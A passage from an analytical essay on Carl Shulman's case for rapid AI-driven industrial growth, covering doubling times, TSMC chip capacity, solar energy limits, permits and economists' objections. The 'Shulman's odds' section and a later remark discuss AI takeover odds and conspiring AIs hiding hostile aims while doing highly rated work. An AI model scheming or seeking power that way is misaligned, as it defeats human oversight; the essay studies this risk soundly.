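The result is extremely sensitive to the doubling time. Binder and Forethought both estimate an initial doubling time of around a year, at which the same lead gives a twofold advantage.

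Shulman thought an industrial lead of thousands to one could break nuclear deterrence. The leader might have thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and might disarm a rival without heavy casualties on either side. A lead of two or four to one would probably not be enough, since countries with small nuclear arsenals already deter countries with much larger economies.

The leader could also take resources that nobody owns. Most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth falls on the oceans and Antarctica, which are largely outside any state's territory. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, but Shulman doubted that this would necessarily stop industrial expansion there. If one country's robots were already on the Moon and the asteroids when its rivals caught up technologically, the gap in resources could be permanent.

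Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the economics in more detail. If larger economies grow faster, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away from the rest. The United States produces only about a quarter, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Britain's share rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and the essay estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This estimate works if American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, since a 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold.

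Copying is a bigger obstacle than trade. Rivals can steal designs or take a robot apart, and American companies would want to sell AI services to foreign factories, so much of the new machinery would be abroad. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. Such an effort would most likely come from a bloc of the United States and its allies, which would extend existing export controls on AI chips. Secrets might leak less once AIs did the research and few humans knew the details, but anyone who bought a robot could still take it apart to copy it.

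In January 2026, Davidson and MacAskill discussed whether a much smaller lead might be enough. They said that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead and therefore military dominance. Shulman had used the 1991 Gulf War to show the military effect of a technological gap of a few decades. If the comparison holds, even the two-fold lead in the table is dangerous. The comparison is less convincing when an economy has doubled by making more of the same robots, because that adds quantity without improving the weapons. Davidson and MacAskill also considered whether authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI but still win the industrial race.

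Shulman thought each bloc would probably dislike being helpless more than it would enjoy being dominant, so all of them could gain from a deal. He thought they would have to negotiate it and work out how to verify it before anyone could see who was winning.

### Shulman's odds

When Patel asked in 2023 how likely a forcible takeover was, Shulman said "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. His estimate covered the overthrow of the world's governments by force or trickery, but not futures in which people willingly share their society with AI. In the 2000s he might have said 10%, because he then expected decades more to prepare.

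Patel was surprised that Shulman wasn't more pessimistic. Shulman answered that training might never produce hostile aims, or might produce them late enough for researchers to find and remove them with AI help. Conspiring AIs would also have to keep doing work that humans rated highly, including plans for suppressing robot rebellions, a constraint no human coup has faced. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that takeover was a serious risk but "not my median outcome", which implies a probability below 50%, consistent with his earlier estimate.

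## From 2024: chips, energy, time and permits as limits on growth

A system of robots and factories can double only as fast as the slowest-growing input it needs. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman thought the world economy could double in well under a year, and the host, Rob Wiblin, asked him about one possible bottleneck after another.

### Chips

Shulman started from the price of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that cost about $30,000. He thought it did roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain, though with less memory. If it did work worth $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or under two weeks.

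That price assumes that chip factories stay in use for years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned factories and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover that $100 billion in one year, it would have needed about $170 billion in revenue. Prices would be about 2.4 times as high, and the payback time would rise to about a month.

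Newer figures give almost the same result. According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company took in $122 billion in 2025 and had spent $167 billion on plant and equipment over five years. Recovering all five years of spending from one year's sales would raise TSMC's prices about 2.4-fold. Including older plant and the suppliers' own factories would raise them further. But TSMC receives only part of what a finished AI chip costs, so the price of the chip would rise by less. The $100 an hour is the weaker assumption, because abundant AI would drive that price down.

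Chip makers expand much more slowly than these calculations would allow. Shulman thought this was mainly because they fear a collapse in demand, which has ruined many TSMC competitors that had built too much. They also struggle to find and train engineers. He expected advanced AI to solve both problems, since the profits would be enormous and AIs could supply the skills.

When an analyst asked in January 2026 whether demand for AI was real, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, answered, "I'm also very nervous about it". In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he explained that he doesn't just add up what customers ask for, because "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC still increased its spending on plant and equipment from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, and planned to spend $60 to $64 billion in 2026. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports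 that TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to grow by about 44%. At that rate, revenue would double in just under two years, although some of the growth may come from higher prices.

Shulman has also been right so far in expecting AI chips to do better than TSMC forecast. In 2023 TSMC said that these chips brought in 6% of its revenue and would reach the teens within five years. They reached a "high-teens percent" in 2025, after two years. In January 2026 TSMC forecast that AI chip revenue would grow by more than 50% a year from 2024 to 2029, compared with about 25% for the whole company. If AI revenue grew by 55% a year from an 18% share in 2025, and total revenue by 25%, AI would bring in about a third of the total by 2028, when the original five years end. By July TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, was calling AI growth "stronger than what we said before", but he gave no new figure.

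TSMC's latest results give a figure only for a wider category, high-performance computing, which also covers ordinary server processors. This category made up 58% of revenue in 2025 and 68% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. Wei said at the time that supply was still far short of demand.

Shulman's claim that fear of a bust would disappear is harder to judge. In his scenario AI already does skilled work, so a new chip pays for itself in weeks. Demand in 2026 was less certain. Before TSMC announced its spending plans in January, Wei spent months checking with cloud companies that their demand was real, and they showed him evidence that AI was helping their business. If they cut their orders anyway, TSMC could end up with the idle factories it fears. That would delay the start of rapid growth, but it wouldn't refute Shulman's account of what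 happens once AI can do the work.

So far AI has done little for chip manufacturing itself. Wei put the productivity gain in TSMC's own factories at 1% or 2%.

### Energy, materials and heat

Energy payback time is how long a power source takes to produce the energy that went into making it. Shulman said the leading solar cells already took less than a year. For thin-film panels in equatorial deserts, studies found a payback time of about eight months. A further tenfold improvement would cut that to less than a month. He thought a one-month doubling time for energy "looks like something we would get to", even after allowing for the energy needed to build new panel factories.

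The tenfold improvement is an assumption. Shulman supported it by pointing out that solar panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 now. But panels can get cheaper because labor or financing costs less, without any drop in the energy needed to purify silicon and melt glass. Shulman also suggested that better cells could convert 40% or 50% of sunlight into electricity, compared with a little over 20% for ordinary panels. That would roughly double their output, so manufacturers would still have to cut the energy used to make each panel about fivefold. Factories that run at night would also need batteries, which take energy to make.

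Shulman expected that if good ores ran out, miners would use poorer ones, with better technology and more energy. This has prevented predicted shortages before. But it makes cheap energy even more important, because poorer ore generally takes more energy per tonne of metal.

Sunlight limits how far this growth can go. People use around 10¹³ watts, and about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% of that would provide 10¹⁶ watts, a thousand times present use. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so energy use would reach that level in ten years if it doubled every year, or in ten months if it doubled every month. Each person's share would be about a million watts, enough to run 50,000 computers as powerful as a human brain if they were also as energy-efficient as one.

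Nuclear power could replace the solar panels, but its waste heat would become a problem. Shulman noted that with enough reactors the oceans would eventually boil. Serious warming would start much earlier. Spread over the Earth's surface, 10¹⁶ watts is about 20 watts per square metre, while doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4. Reactors would therefore warm the Earth as much as doubled carbon dioxide once they produced about 200 times present energy use, which is fewer than eight doublings away. Solar panels add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the Earth anyway.

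Shulman expected further growth to move into space, where he estimated there is 2 billion times as much energy. But an AI that wanted power over people wouldn't need to expand into space, since an industry hundreds of times the size of today's would be more than enough.

### Does complexity slow copying?

Wiblin noticed that complicated organisms multiply slowly. Duckweed can double in a couple of days, while mice perhaps need a couple of months. Human populations grow by about 4% a year at best. An economy that has to reproduce its own chip factories might therefore take years to double.

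Shulman agreed that the trend is real, but thought much of it came from the difficulty of finding food, since a wild chicken uses most of its energy searching for it. With unlimited feed, a farmed chicken grows much bigger in six weeks than a wild adult. Human children must also spend years learning what adults already know, whereas anyone can copy a trained AI in full.

The point about learning is convincing, but the chicken example is weaker. A chicken takes six weeks to put on weight, and at that age it is still months away from laying an egg. It also depends on farms and feed mills that people built. Forethought accepts that small things copy themselves faster, partly because having more surface relative to their volume lets them take in materials more quickly. It concludes that an industrial explosion would favour smaller and smaller machines, and eventually nanotechnology. That might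 answer Wiblin's objection, but it would make the argument depend on nanotechnology, which Shulman wanted to do without.

Wiblin also doubted that fast-growing companies were a good precedent, because they take trained people and equipment from the rest of the economy. Shulman replied that Tesla and Amazon had to build real factories and warehouses. Tesla also came to buy so much of the world's supply of its type of battery that it couldn't simply have diverted them from other customers. He said companies like these had grown by 30% to 50% a year, or doubled every 1.7 to 2.6 years. With AI, they would no longer have to wait for people to learn the job.

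That would leave the machinery as the limit. Shulman said the question was how long machine tools have to run to make an equal mass of machine tools, but he gave no figure and argued instead from the payback times of solar panels. Binder's estimate of around a year for the US economy includes machine tools.

### Steps that take time

More workers can't speed up every process. Shulman's examples were pregnancy, crystals that need days to grow and metal that has to cool. Wiblin suggested switching to other materials or growing more crystals at once. Growing more at once would increase total output, but it wouldn't make the first crystals ready any sooner.

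A simple model shows how much such delays matter. Suppose a factory takes d years to build, then produces its own cost every P years, and the owners put everything it earns into new factories. The growth rate g satisfies

g = (1/P) × e^(−gd)

and the doubling time is 0.69/g.

| Payback time once running | Doubling time if building is instant | If building takes 3 months | If building takes 18 months |
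|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.7 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 8 months | 10 months | 17 months |

Forethought estimates that a new factory now takes one to two years to build, or under a year if the builder really tries. In October 2026, TSMC announced another factory in Tainan for 3-nanometre chips, which it already knows how to make. 张 reports that TSMC plans to start volume production there in the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, within Forethought's one-to-two-year range.

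If building takes 18 months, even a one-month payback gives a doubling time of six months. That still supports Shulman's claim of growth within months, but a one-month doubling time would require builders to finish complex factories in weeks. Forethought thinks building that fast would be very expensive and would probably need significant new technology.

Physical experiments might cause longer delays. Shulman again relied on simulation and parallel trials, citing AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. Some questions would still take decades to answer, such as how a human brain develops over 80 years, but he had not found a good candidate for a "showstopper" in industry.

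Chip manufacturing is probably the best candidate. In July 2026 Wei said that developing a new generation of chip technology, building the factories and reaching full production takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts". He has a commercial reason to say this, because it discourages customers from trying a competitor, but the technical reason is sound. An advanced wafer takes roughly three months to pass through a factory, and engineers need the results of one trial before they can plan the next. They can test many variations at once, but four successive rounds of trials would still take a year. Forethought likewise expects some technologies to speed up only after an industrial explosion has begun, because researchers will need more equipment for experiments.

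Slow experiments limit technological progress more than they limit growth, because robots could copy chip factories that already work. But Shulman's shortest doubling times rely on better technology, including the tenfold improvement in solar power.

### Permits and havens

Growth on this scale would eventually require building the equivalent of thousands of nuclear power plants every couple of months. Wiblin thought the world was struggling to build a dozen a year, and many rich countries make it hard to build even housing. TSMC still has to meet permit requirements in Arizona, despite strong government support.

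Shulman replied that only a few places have to allow the growth. If the United States refused, a country such as the United Arab Emirates could multiply its income a hundredfold by allowing it, and others would see the result. He added that AI lawyers and officials would make the paperwork easier.

Shulman thought nuclear power was a poor comparison. France gets cheap electricity from its reactors but can't supply the whole world with it, so a few willing countries capture only a small part of the possible benefit. No country lost the Cold War because it built too few power plants, either. Robots and factories could keep multiplying in one willing country, then spread to its trading partners, the oceans and space. They would also bring military strength, and he pointed out that every great power either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them.

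The weakness of this argument is that a haven would need equipment from countries that might object. Shulman noted that the Netherlands makes the lithography machines essential for the most advanced chips, and that its cooperation matters greatly to American export controls. Even with willing investors, a haven in the desert couldn't start making such chips without those machines. Until a haven has its own supply chain, a fairly small group of governments could slow it down.

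Wiblin thought people might want to slow growth after a few doublings, because they would by then be rich, frightened and better able to monitor agreements. Shulman had "reasonable hope" that the world wouldn't go at full speed, and said that doubling every year instead of every month might be a good trade. He doubted that governments would restrict growth drastically, because each would worry that others were going faster.

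### What economists expect

Wiblin asked why growth wasn't rising already if computers were so powerful. Shulman answered that computers had done only a small part of the economy's work, so doubling the world's computing power had historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He added that the world had very little computing power compared with human brainpower. Ten million H100s, if each equaled one human brain, would add about 0.1% to the world's 8 billion brains.

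The objection Shulman heard most from economists was based on the Baumol effect. When some industries become much more productive, their goods get cheaper, and the industries that haven't improved take up a growing share of the economy. Farming, for example, once employed most people and is now a small part of rich economies. If AI transformed everything except a few kinds of work, those few could hold back total growth.

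Shulman thought many versions of the argument that unautomated jobs would limit growth assume that AI has failed to learn those jobs. People learn to do management and marketing, so an AI that can learn any human job can do them too. For any work AI still couldn't do, he argued that if a sector's share of the economy rose from 1% to 99% because output everywhere else had increased a thousandfold, people would already be about a hundred times richer.

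His arithmetic works for a sector that small. Suppose a share s of the economy doesn't grow at all while everything else grows G-fold, and people are fairly reluctant to substitute one for the other (an elasticity of substitution of one half). Total output then grows by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/G)

With G = 1,000, output grows 91-fold if the stagnant share is 1%, tenfold if it is 10%, and 3.3-fold if it is 30%. So the argument depends on how much work AI and robots can't do.

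Shulman relied on a 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu tested common objections to growth of 30% a year or more. He said they had found it hard to rule out such growth without implausible assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu were more cautious in the review, where they considered explosive growth plausible but high confidence unwarranted.

Many economists still expect much less growth than Shulman does. In September 2026 the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported an estimate by the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion that AI could add 1.08 percentage points to annual productivity growth. According to Yicai's summary, whether that gain lasts depends on competition policy, education and labour markets. The estimate doesn't directly contradict Shulman if it is about AI that leaves many jobs to people, the kind he thought economists usually had in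 mind.

The Baumol effect also matters less for power than for living standards. If people insisted on human nannies and waiters, measured growth might slow, but robots could keep building factories and weapons. Work that AI can't do could stop them only if it were needed to produce robots, chips or energy.

Wiblin asked how likely it was that a transition broadly like this would clearly begin within 20 years, or by 2044. Shulman said it was "more likely than not". He was unsure whether better software alone could start it or whether AI would also need many more chips. He thought it "quite likely" that automated industry would eventually multiply until it reached natural resource limits, and said this could happen whether humans or AIs were in charge.
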